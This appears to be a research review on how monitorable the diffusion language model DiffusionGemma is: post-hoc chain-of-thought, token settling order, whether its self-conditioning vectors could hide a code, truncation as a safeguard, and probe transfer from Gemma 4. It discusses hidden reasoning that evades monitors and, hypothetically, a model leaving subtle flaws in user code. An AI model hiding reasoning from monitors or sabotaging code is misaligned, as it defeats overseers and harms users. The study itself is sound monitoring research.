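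Asking a model for its reasoning doesn't necessarily make it write the reasoning before the answer. On grade-school maths problems, Yeom and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the rate of answer-first responses from 16% to 25%. An overseer who adds that line to see the model's working may get more text written after the answer was fixed.

The early answers were partly premature. In a multiple-choice version of the task, the researchers reserved one position for the answer and blocked the model from filling it until halfway through the run. As a control, they blocked a reasoning token that would have settled at about the same time as the answer. Blocking the answer gave higher accuracy than blocking the reasoning token, by 2.5 percentage points for LLaDA and 13.9 for Dream. So the reasoning improved the answer when the model had to wait for it. Dream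 filled the reserved position very early when it wasn't blocked, so its late answers on the maths problems may not be a fixed trait.

None of this applies directly to DiffusionGemma. Once LLaDA has fixed an answer, it writes all later reasoning around it, whereas DiffusionGemma can still change its answer, as it did with the square numbers.

### Damaging the chain of thought

The Alignment Forum researchers tested DiffusionGemma itself. They let the model solve a problem, then had it produce the answer again with its chain of thought held fixed at every denoising step. They left the chain intact in some runs and replaced a fraction of its tokens with random ones in others. If damaging the chain often changes the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning, but if the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have had no effect on it.

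They compared this flip rate with the difficulty of the problem and with the denoising step after which the answer stopped changing. Three language models rated the difficulty, seeing only the question and the correct answer, and the step was the median of five runs. The problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains of several operations.

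On harder problems, damaging the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later. The researchers also tracked the model's uncertainty through one run of each problem. The model became certain of the answer before it was certain of the chain of thought on problems where damage didn't change the answer, but only afterwards on the others.

This is fairly reassuring, because it suggests that DiffusionGemma writes post-hoc reasoning mainly for problems it can solve without any, which is where an overseer least needs the reasoning. It also fits Bürger and colleagues' view that a chain of thought is most informative about computations too long for a single pass.

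However, the test covers puzzles with a correct answer, not decisions that someone might want to hide. There is also no equivalent test for Gemma 4, so we can't tell whether the conversion to diffusion made post-hoc reasoning more common. Random tokens are a further problem because this model was trained to recognise them as noise and predict what belongs in their place. It may have reconstructed some of the missing steps, in which case the flip rate understates how much the answer depended on them. A coherent but wrong step would be a harder test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this by injecting errors into a chain of thought and checking whether the continuation follows them.

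### The order in which tokens settle

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured how far DiffusionGemma departs from left-to-right writing in general. It recorded the step at which the sampler first accepted each token across 600 responses to six kinds of prompt.

They summarised the order with Kendall's τ, which is the number of token pairs accepted in left-to-right order minus the number accepted in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. If four tokens are accepted in the order first, second, fourth, third, then five of the six pairs are in left-to-right order and one is reversed, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A strict left-to-right order scores 1, and an order unrelated to position scores about 0. The researchers used a version that corrects for ties.

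| Prompt | Kendall's τ | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON data | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right, though not strictly, on everything except JSON, a structured data format. A simulated writer that filled in blocks of 16 tokens strictly in order would score about 0.95 on most of these prompts. The tendency is stronger at a coarser scale. On the maths problems, the score rose from 0.59 when the researchers grouped tokens in fours to 0.91 when they used blocks of 64. An overseer can therefore assume that the start of a canvas mostly settled before its end, but shouldn't assume that the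 words within a sentence settled in the order they appear.

The Alignment Forum researchers found that the order in which tokens settle also adapts to the task. They compared graduate-level science questions, poems, and a task that required the reasoning in reverse. The order followed the logic of each task, with some bias towards left to right. This is some evidence that the order roughly traces the reasoning.

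The record is coarse, however. When the sampler accepts 25 tokens in one step, a whole line of working can settle at the same time as its result, and the record doesn't show which came first. In the JSON responses, 72% of pairs settled together, so the score of about zero is based on only the remaining 28%. The sampler also sometimes takes back a token it has accepted. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such cases, and only 220 of the 600 responses had none. The scores changed little when they used only those 220.

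They also had to leave out the padding. The padding at the end of the canvas settles first, so including it gave a τ of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. This early settling fits the early length prediction in the photosynthesis example.

### Do the drafts make up for the lost order?

In their summary of the study, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels and colleagues say they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than an autoregressive model, because any token in a canvas may have helped produce any other.

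DiffusionGemma leaves a record that autoregressive text lacks, because a diffusion model's drafts contain its current best answer at every step. An autoregressive model that settled on an answer before reasoning still prints it at the end, and detecting this takes experiments or probes. Engels and colleagues point out that if a diffusion model converges on an answer in one step and then spends many more on the explanation, it probably reached the answer by a shallower route than the explanation suggests.

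The record may also help to predict mistakes. Asaria and colleagues tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by how certain the model was when the sampler accepted its tokens. The AUC was 0.75 on maths problems but 0.47, no better than chance, on factual questions. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, and an autoregressive model's token probabilities might do as well.

The reply seems right about one question, whether the answer settled before the reasoning did. The drafts are better evidence of that than any autoregressive text, but they are much weaker evidence of which words led to which. Yeom and colleagues say that their log of permanent tokens doesn't show the order of computation inside the network. In a simple arithmetic example from *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025), the answer 3 was already in place halfway through the run, while the step "2/2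 = 1" was still masked. The draft would look the same whether the model had guessed or had done the division internally and written it out later.

We don't yet know whether the drafts help an actual monitor. Engels and colleagues suggest giving a monitor the most probable tokens from each step, and think this could even make a diffusion model more monitorable than a similar autoregressive one. They also propose fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to plan during its denoising steps and keep the plan out of its final answer. This would give a monitor some misbehaviour to catch, which their own tests did not include.

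## Can the information passed between denoising steps be read as words?

DiffusionGemma's drafts consist of ordinary tokens, but its self-conditioning state consists of vectors, which can carry much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 262,000 conveys at most 18 bits, since 2¹⁸ is about 262,000. The state at the same position is a weighted blend of all those tokens. If the model had learned to use the small weights as a code, it could pass information between steps that never appeared on the canvas. The figure of 28.6 times Gemma 4's opaque serial depth allows for this possibility.

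The way the model builds the state makes such a code harder to hide. The weights are the probabilities the model has computed for its next draft, so an overseer who records them has the whole state and doesn't need to decode any vectors. Each weight is also the chance that the sampler draws that token as its candidate, so it would draw a code word with a weight of 0.3 about three times in ten. A code could last longer at uncertain positions, which the sampler overwrites with noise, but a run normally ends only once the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at almost every position.

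Training also discourages the model from using these probabilities as a code. In the first stage, the developers scored them on how well they predicted the original text. The fine-tuning recipe in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* sets the state to zero for half of the training examples, so a model trained that way must also be able to work from the canvas alone.

A code could still be hidden in the smallest weights, because a token with a probability of one in a thousand rarely reaches the canvas. Engels and colleagues tested for this by deleting the small weights and checking whether the model got worse.

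### Deleting the unlikely words

They tried keeping either the k most probable tokens at each position or every token with a probability of at least p. In both cases, they left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens.

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.70, "dark" 0.25 and "deep" 0.02, with the last 0.03 scattered over thousands of tokens. A cutoff of 0.03 keeps "red" and "dark" and pools the other 0.05. The new state at that position is

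0.70 · e(red) + 0.25 · e(dark) + 0.05 · ē

where e gives a token's embedding and ē is the average embedding of all the discarded tokens. Because the vocabulary is so large, ē is almost the same vector whichever few tokens survive. The total weight of the unlikely tokens is still there, but anything encoded in their relative weights is gone.

The researchers applied this at every position and every step, then reran benchmarks in programming, competition maths and graduate-level science with written reasoning switched on. Scores tended to rise as the researchers kept more tokens, and matched the unmodified model's at k = 8 or p = 0.03. A cutoff of 0.03 keeps at most 33 tokens at a position, since the probabilities of 34 would add up to more than 1, and it keeps only one where the model is confident.

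This is stronger evidence than decoding the state would be, because deleting the small weights should have lowered the scores if the answers had depended on a code in them. Engels and colleagues add that their method may overstate how much the deletion harms performance, because the model was never trained on such an even spread of leftover probability.

The test has two limitations. The kept tokens retain their exact probabilities, so even the difference between 0.61 and 0.62 could carry information to the next step. The scores are also averages, which could hide a few problems where truncation seriously hurts performance. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

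### What the surviving words are

Truncation helps an overseer only if the surviving tokens make sense. To find out, the researchers ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens per response and made it use all 48 steps on each canvas. Then they compared each surviving token with the finished text and gave it the first label that fitted:

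| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Final token | It matches the finished token at the same position |
| Nearby token | It matches a finished token up to 10 positions away |
| Similar to final | Its embedding is among the 50 closest to that of the finished token |
| Similar to nearby | Its embedding is among the 50 closest to that of a finished token up to 10 positions away |
| Other | None of the above |

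More than 85% of the tokens that passed the 0.03 cutoff got one of the first four labels, even at the earliest steps. With the top-8 rule, many tokens were labelled "other", particularly at late steps.

The two rules differ most when the model is confident. If it gives "river" a probability of 0.99, the cutoff keeps only "river". The top-8 rule keeps seven more tokens, which share less than 0.01 between them and are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning. Their benchmark results make it unlikely that the model depends on them, at least on those tasks, because the 0.03 cutoff removes them and the scores stay about the same.

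The labels are broad, but a token picked at random would rarely qualify. A window of 21 positions, with 50 similar tokens for each, covers at most about 1,070 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. A comma or "the", however, would qualify almost anywhere.

The early steps are the most relevant, because a default run usually stops after about twelve. By the later steps of a 48-step run, the text is often settled, so the leading tokens unsurprisingly match it.

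A token labelled "other" may still be readable. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* suggests that some of these tokens are guesses at a different meaning of the sentence, or intermediate results. The 3 that DiffusionGemma replaced with "Gold" was one such intermediate result. An overseer should probably look at the "other" tokens first, since they may contain information that is missing from the finished text.

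### How many words does the model need?

The Alignment Forum researchers repeated the truncation experiment and argued that the model can manage with even fewer tokens. They describe the original result as a significant drop in performance, which is stronger than what Engels and colleagues reported. In the original experiment, keeping eight tokens was enough to match the baseline, but scores fell under the strictest settings, and it was unclear why.

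The Alignment Forum researchers found that the truncated model often repeated one token and never reached an answer. DiffusionGemma had failed in the same way earlier in its training, before it learned to work in few steps. A model stuck in a loop gets the problem wrong even if it has the information to solve it, so the lower score was poor evidence that the deleted probabilities had contained part of the solution.

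They then made the sampler gentler:

| Setting | Default | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, start to end | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy bound for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The lower entropy bound makes the sampler accept fewer tokens at a time. For four positions with entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.9, the sampler accepts three tokens under the default bound and two under the lower one. The higher temperatures keep the predictions from sharpening too early, and the extra steps leave more time for corrections. All three changes helped, and together they prevented most of the loops. With this sampler, the model did nearly as well using only the top token at each position as it did using the full state.

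This result is for a slower configuration than the one people normally use. The extra steps let the model write more of its guesses on the canvas and revise them, which might make up for losing the runner-up words. So DiffusionGemma can solve these problems without the runner-ups, but it may still use them to save time at its default speed. For the default sampler, the best evidence is still the original finding of eight tokens or a 0.03 cutoff.

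A general improvement in the model probably doesn't fully explain why the extra steps helped. In the technical report, the untruncated model improved only slightly beyond 48 steps on science questions and code. Those tests used a fixed temperature and no early stopping, so the comparison is loose, but the results are consistent with the gentler sampler helping mainly by stopping the loops.

### When runner-up words change the answer

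The Alignment Forum researchers also looked for tasks in which lower-ranked words do affect the result. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma to pick a capital letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later. The model consistently wrote G and J.

Partway through a run, G was the most probable letter at the first position, with some probability on other letters. The researchers raised the probability of H, but kept it below G's, and let the run continue. One step later, the most probable letter at the second position had changed from J, which is three letters after G, to K, which is three letters after H. A log of only the most probable tokens would have shown G followed by K, with nothing to explain the mistake.

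They then raised several runner-up letters at once. They counted a trial as successful only if the correct answer for every raised letter rose by more than the average change in the answers for the other letters. Trials succeeded more often than chance would predict, so the model can add three to each of several candidate letters in parallel.

The researchers suggest a simple mechanism. If the network represents the alphabet as points on a circle, then moving three letters along is a rotation R by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is a linear operation, which means it acts on each part of a mixture separately:

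R(0.6 · G + 0.3 · H) = 0.6 · R(G) + 0.3 · R(H) = 0.6 · J + 0.3 · K

Multiplying a letter's place in the alphabet by three would triple its angle, which is not a linear operation on the circle. The researchers found no significant effect when they tried multiplication or absolute value. That fits the proposed mechanism, although they didn't trace it inside the network. It also suggests that this kind of parallel computation is limited to operations that suit how the model represents its inputs.

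The researchers inserted the runner-up in the letter task, but DiffusionGemma produced and used its own in the palindrome example. There, the phrase "All for one and one for all" was gaining probability. By deleting its tokens from the state partway through the run, the researchers could stop the phrase from replacing the sentence about falling leaves. The phrase's early probability therefore helped cause the switch. If the network had been deriving the phrase anew from the prompt at every step, the deletion should have made little difference.

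The researchers found this example by looking for one, so we can't infer from it how often runner-ups decide an answer. In both tasks, though, a person could read the relevant part of the state as a short list of letters or phrases, and neither task showed any sign of a message that couldn't be put into words.

### Is a readable mixture enough for monitoring?

The evidence that the state can be read as words is good for ordinary problem solving but much weaker for misbehaviour. The truncation experiments measured whether the model still got the right answers. A model could in principle use the small weights to carry a decision that doesn't affect its benchmark scores, such as leaving a subtle flaw in a user's code. To test for this, researchers would need to truncate the state in a version of DiffusionGemma that misbehaves and measure whether it misbehaves more or less often.

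Developers could also use truncation as a safeguard by leaving the 0.03 cutoff on whenever the model runs. The model then couldn't pass a code through the relative weights of unlikely tokens, whatever it had learned in training, and the benchmarks suggest that this would reduce quality little or not at all. This seems more useful than observing that the current model doesn't appear to have such a code. The cutoff wouldn't stop the model from using ordinary words with a private meaning, or from encoding something in the exact probabilities of the tokens that remain.

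Even a normal chain of thought can mislead its reader, and Engels and colleagues think the risk is greater with words extracted from vectors, because calling them interpretable may lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless. They also warn that extensive further training on outcomes alone could make a model's internal states much harder to read.

Being able to read the state also doesn't make the model algorithmically transparent. The truncation results from Engels and colleagues support only variable transparency, so the technical report overstates their findings when it cites them as showing that the vectors preserve algorithmic transparency.

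### Vectors that need not be mixtures of words

DiffusionGemma's state is readable largely because its designers chose to build it from token embeddings. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a diffusion language model with a different design, which passes an internal vector from one denoising step to the next alongside the sampled tokens. The design doesn't require this vector to be a blend of token embeddings, so no list of token probabilities fully describes it.

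CODI, a method for making autoregressive models reason without writing, shows what an overseer might face in that case. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to produce six vectors instead of a written chain of thought before answering a question. The model puts the last internal vector from each pass through a small network and uses the result as its next input. To teach the model what these vectors should contain, the researchers also had it write out its reasoning. They then trained it so that its activations just before the answer were similar with and without the written reasoning.

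With CODI, GPT-2 (a small, old language model) solved 43.7% of grade-school maths problems, nearly as many as with written reasoning (44.1%) and far more than with no reasoning (19.1%).

People can still read some of what these vectors contain. The researchers compared each vector with the model's word embeddings and looked at the five closest matches. For problems the model answered correctly, the matches contained the right intermediate result 97.1% of the time when there was one such result, 83.9% when there were two, and 75.0% when there were three. In one example they examined closely, the vectors between the intermediate results decoded to seemingly meaningless words.

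CODI's vectors seem to carry useful information beyond the words decoded from them. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out just the intermediate results that they had decoded, it solved 34.0% of the problems. Adding the arithmetic operators raised this to 35.7%, still well below CODI's 43.7%. This is weaker evidence than a truncation test because it compares separately trained models. A closer equivalent would replace CODI's vectors with their nearest words while the model was running.

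Longer calculations are harder to follow. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model with CODI on chains of arithmetic in which every intermediate value is known. Each value comes from the one before:

new value = old value × next input + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the model starts at 3, moves to 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then to 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. Liang and Pan read the model's vectors with the logit lens, which scores an internal vector against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final output. They could decode the middle value at all six vectors in two-step problems like this one, and both middle values in three-step problems. In problems with four or more steps, they could usually recover only the last one or two middle values.

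They argue that the model can do this because some multiplications discard information about earlier inputs. If the next input is 10, for example, 13 and 18 both lead to 31, so the model no longer needs to keep track of which value it had. When the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except a multiple of that prime keeps different values distinct, so every earlier input still matters. With prime divisors, the model's accuracy fell, and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to decode.

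Liang and Pan also found that the model didn't use the middle value everywhere they could read it. They gave the model two-step problems with the second input changed, then copied in activations from a run with the correct input. Copying them at the start of the reasoning or at the first two vectors often restored the right answer, but copying them at the later vectors never did, even though the middle value was still readable there.

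## How far do the internal representations overlap with those of an autoregressive model?

Probes built for Gemma 4 are more likely to work on DiffusionGemma if the conversion left Gemma 4's internal organisation largely intact. Researchers measure the overlap between two models by running the same inputs through both, recording the activations at the same layer and calculating a similarity score. Two common scores are cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA), and one can be high when the other is low.

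### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity compares two vectors at a time. If h is one model's activation for an input and g is the other model's, then

cos(h, g) = (h · g) / (‖h‖ ‖g‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, but it takes coordinates literally, comparing the fifth number in one vector with the fifth number in the other. That makes sense for a model and its descendant, which start with the same coordinates. It makes little sense for models trained separately, because, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains, these may carry out the same computation in rotated or reordered coordinates.

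CKA compares whole sets of activations. Put one model's activations for n inputs into a matrix X, with one row per input, and the other model's into Y. Then subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator compares two tables, each listing how similar every pair of inputs is within one model. CKA is therefore high when inputs that resemble each other in one model also resemble each other in the other. It ignores rotations, changes of overall scale and any constant vector added to every activation.

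CKA is sensitive to the stretching of individual directions, and the directions along which activations vary most have the largest effect on the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score that ignored every reversible linear change couldn't distinguish between models with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Because of this sensitivity, CKA can fall even when no information has been lost and a newly trained linear probe would work as well as before.

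### High overlap with a broken probe, and the reverse

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, with a harmful request at (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−1, 0). A probe reads the first coordinate and flags the request if it is positive. Retraining then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cosine similarity between each request's old and new activations is 0. The CKA score is 1, because the only non-zero entry in YᵀX is 2 and XᵀX and YᵀY both have a norm of 2, which gives 2² / (2 × 2). The old probe now reads 0 for both requests and can't separate them, although the second coordinate still separates them.

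Now suppose two harmful requests start at (1, 0) and two harmless ones at (−1, 0), and retraining moves them to (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The second coordinate now encodes something unrelated to harm, such as the language of the request. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 1/√10, or about 0.32, for every request. The numerator of CKA is 4² = 16, the norm of XᵀX is 4, and that of YᵀY is √(4² + 36²), or about 36.2, so CKA is about 0.11. The old probe still works perfectly because the first coordinate hasn't changed.

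A probe can fail after retraining even when cosine similarity and CKA are both high. Suppose a model represents a harmful request as (10, 1) and a harmless one as (10, −1), and the probe classifies them by the sign of the second coordinate. If retraining swaps the two points, the probe gets both requests wrong. Yet each request's old and new representations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because the first coordinate is large and unchanged. CKA is 1 because centring removes that coordinate, and the old and new sets of points are then mirror images.

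| Change in the activations | Cosine | CKA | Old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | Can't separate the classes |
| Large unrelated feature added | 0.32 | 0.11 | Perfect |
| Classes swapped along a minor direction | 0.98 | 1 | Always wrong |

The degree of overlap doesn't determine whether a monitor will work, because both scores summarise the whole activation space, whereas a linear probe reads a single direction in it. *Unraveling Syntax* also cautions that CKA can't identify which features two models share. Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA to compare 14 language models in pairs, and concludes that models can have similar representations but differ in their reasoning.

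The two scores are still useful for diagnosis. If cosine similarity is low but CKA is high, the activations may only have rotated. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a way to check this, called aligned cosine similarity, which finds the rotation that best fits one model's activations to the other's and then takes the cosine. The same rotation could repair the old probe, and finding it requires only unlabelled text run through both models.

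### What changed between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma

The Alignment Forum researchers ran the same texts through Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma and compared the activations using both scores. The activations became less similar with depth. The researchers call the drop "rather large" but published the values only in a chart.

Continued training and bidirectional attention each lowered the similarity between the two models' representations. DiffusionGemma's weights work with either causal or bidirectional attention, so the two effects can be measured separately. Running both models with causal attention shows the effect of the continued training. Switching DiffusionGemma to bidirectional attention, with the same weights, then shows the additional effect of the attention.

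DiffusionGemma processes the prompt and finished canvases with causal attention, so only the changed weights affect a probe that reads them. For a probe that reads a canvas during denoising, the change in attention matters too.

Some loss of similarity with depth is unsurprising. Both models start from similar token embeddings, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which can introduce further differences, and later layers work on inputs that already differ.

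The training objective may widen the gap in the last layers. Gemma 4 uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, whereas the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes training the model to predict the token at that same position. During denoising, the two models' final layers must therefore produce different outputs at the same position. Nobody has measured how much of the drop this explains.

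Bidirectional attention can also change a vector by giving it more information. In "the bank of the river", a causal model processes "bank" before it has seen "river", while a bidirectional model can use "river" to work out what "bank" means. The vectors for "bank" will differ even if both models represent riverbanks in the same way.

The Alignment Forum researchers first took the drop as a sign that the conversion had significantly reorganised the representations. But most of the probes fitted to Gemma 4 still worked when the researchers tried them on DiffusionGemma. The example with the added feature shows how both findings can be true.

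### Does training from scratch produce different representations?

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether diffusion training changes representations less when it starts from an autoregressive model, which can't be determined from DiffusionGemma alone. It compares LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5, the family of autoregressive models from which Dream was adapted.

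They didn't measure the overlap between models directly. Instead, they measured how much each model's activations change from one layer to the next:

similarity at layer ℓ = cos(h_ℓ, h_ℓ₊₁)

They calculated this for each token, averaged it over tokens and prompts, and repeated it at several denoising steps for the diffusion models. They also took the cosine between neighbouring tokens at one layer. They rejected CKA because it needs a whole set of examples and can't score a single token. For LLaDA the choice may not matter much, since *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds a similarly smooth progression through the layers with both cosine and CKA.

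In LLaDA, the similarity between consecutive layers stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then fell to its lowest values in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau. In both models, it dipped as early as layers 2 to 6, and their similarity profiles matched closely throughout the network.

LLaDA also represented neighbouring tokens differently from Qwen2.5 and Dream. In LLaDA's first 16 layers, the vectors of neighbouring tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and they became clearly distinct only later. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the vectors changed substantially from one token to the next at every depth, which Goel and colleagues call recency bias. They conclude that LLaDA's early layers represent the sequence as a whole, whereas Dream kept the token-by-token pattern of the autoregressive model it was built from. The many identical mask symbols in LLaDA's drafts probably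 make neighbouring vectors more alike, but Dream's drafts contain them too, so masks can't fully explain the difference.

A layer can do something important even when its input and output have a high cosine similarity. If it adds a vector at right angles to its input and a fifth as long, the similarity is still 0.98, and a probe might rely on that small addition. Goel and colleagues therefore removed layers and checked whether the models still worked.

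### Skipping layers

They ranked the layers by how little each one changed the activations, then ran the model without the highest-ranked ones, never skipping two adjacent layers. The table shows the results as a percentage of each model's score with all its layers, averaged over two maths and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
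| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream 7B base | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85% | 43% | 5% |

LLaDA lost very little performance when six of its 32 layers were skipped, while the other models nearly stopped working with that many skipped. The layers it could spare were mostly in the first 40–60% of the network, which fits the plateau. But a layer seems to be dispensable mainly when its neighbours are still there. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on grade-school maths when the skipped layers were spread out, but only 40% when consecutive layers could be skipped.

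Goel and colleagues infer that diffusion training partly changed the structure Dream inherited, because the base version of Dream did better than Qwen2.5 with four or more layers missing. The fairer comparison is between the two Instruct models, which were both trained further to follow instructions, and there Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers missing. So the test gives little reason to think that Dream acquired LLaDA's redundancy.

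It is less clear that diffusion caused the redundancy in LLaDA, because LLaDA differs from Qwen2.5 in architecture and training data, and is the only model in the study trained by diffusion from the start. Training two otherwise identical models from scratch, one by diffusion and one autoregressively, would isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Similar profiles, different circuits

The match between the profiles of Dream and Qwen2.5 is also weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because the profiles measure how much each layer changes a vector but not what the layer contributes. If every activation in Dream were rotated in the same way, the cosines between its layers would stay the same, yet every probe trained on Qwen2.5 might fail on Dream.

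Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated how strongly each connection between a model's components affects its answer, then kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each of Qwen2.5 and Dream. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They also calculated the average layer at which the important computation takes place, weighting each layer by its effect.

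They used four tasks. Two can be solved by reading from left to right: identifying the recipient in a short story, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two depend on the whole sequence: filling in a missing phrase between two passages, and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown).

| Task | Overlap | Shared connections (calculated from the overlap) | Average layer, Qwen2.5 | Average layer, Dream |
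|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a story | 0.193 | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Later year | 0.290 | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | about 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

In the story task, accuracy fell to 28.1% when the researchers removed the shared connections, but stayed at about 92% when they removed the same number of other connections at random. On Countdown, Dream used almost none of Qwen2.5's strongest connections, and its computation had moved to much earlier layers. In the missing-phrase task, the computation also moved to earlier layers, even though many of the strongest connections remained.

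These results cover only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. The exact overlap changes with the number of connections kept, but the shift towards earlier layers on the two whole-sequence tasks persisted at every number tested, from 50 to 1,000.

Even where the connections survived, the components could change what they represented. In the story task, some of Qwen2.5's most important components aligned with people's names, such as "Dan" and "Ben". Some of Dream's aligned with other proper nouns, such as "Browser" and "Kremlin", and the evidence about names was spread over more components. A monitor that uses a few components may therefore transfer less well to a converted model than a probe that reads the whole residual stream.

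How much a model inherits also varies between conversions. Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA, another masked model adapted from an autoregressive one. The overlap was only 0.088 on the story task and 0.054 on the later-year task, although the shift towards early layers on Countdown was almost the same. An overseer can't assume a converted model has kept a particular representation just because Dream or DiffusionGemma did.

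### Extending the results to models trained by diffusion

The success of Gemma 4's probes on DiffusionGemma is weak evidence that probes would work on a model like LLaDA. DiffusionGemma started with Gemma 4's representations, and training had to change them only enough to make denoising work, whereas LLaDA was trained from scratch. A probe trained directly on LLaDA may still work just as well.

If LLaDA's early layers carry much the same information as each other, reading many of them adds little to a monitor, and averaging over neighbouring tokens should lose less there than in Dream. But both predictions rest on cosine similarities, which can miss a small but important feature, so it is still worth testing probes at several depths.

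DiffusionGemma uses random-token noise and has had reinforcement learning, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models with either feature. The evidence from Dream makes it plausible that DiffusionGemma kept much of the structure of the autoregressive model it was adapted from. But Dream also kept predicting the next token from each position, which may have helped preserve its structure.

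The gap in the evidence matters less if most future diffusion models are converted from autoregressive models. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes this approach as common practice, because it avoids the cost of training from scratch.

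## Do probes and lenses fitted to an autoregressive model still work on the diffusion model?

Most probes fitted to Gemma 4 keep working on DiffusionGemma, even though the two models' activations grow less alike with depth. The Alignment Forum researchers tested this on 56 datasets from SAE-Probes, a public benchmark. Each dataset contains texts labelled yes or no for one concept, such as clickbait.

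For each concept, they ran the texts through Gemma 4, recorded the residual stream at the last token and fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear probe that turns its score into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

They used up to 1,024 training examples for most concepts, held back 256 more, and chose the layer with the highest AUC on held-out examples. Then they applied the same w and b to DiffusionGemma's activations, once with causal attention and once with bidirectional attention. They also fitted probes to DiffusionGemma in each mode, so they could test probes from every source on every target.

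Gemma 4's probes kept most of their AUC on DiffusionGemma, averaged over the 56 concepts. The clickbait probe's scores on its two example texts changed so little that the old alarm threshold would still have worked on those texts. But a few probes could fail without changing the average much. If five of the 56 had dropped from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.5, the average would have fallen by only 0.04.

Probes both fitted and applied in DiffusionGemma's bidirectional mode had a somewhat higher AUC. This may mean that bidirectional attention organises information better, but the researchers point out that DiffusionGemma may also have benefited from longer training. Comparing its two modes would hold the weights fixed, but the extra training may still have favoured the bidirectional mode, because denoising relies on it.

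### From transfer to monitoring

The conversion evidently left many concepts where Gemma 4's probes can find them, but it doesn't follow that the probes would make good monitors.

Choosing the layer by its score on the held-out test examples can inflate the AUC, because the best layer's score is partly due to chance. With 128 positive and 128 negative examples, for instance, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoided this bias by choosing the layer for probes that detect harmful requests without looking at the test examples. The bias probably doesn't explain the transfer, though. The Alignment Forum researchers chose the layers that suited Gemma 4, which should raise Gemma 4's own scores at least as much as the transferred ones.

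More seriously, the probes may detect little more than vocabulary. A classifier that counts words would transfer perfectly between any two models because it uses neither model's activations. Transfer is therefore stronger evidence of shared representations when the probe also outperforms a classifier given only the text, but the Alignment Forum researchers report no such comparison.

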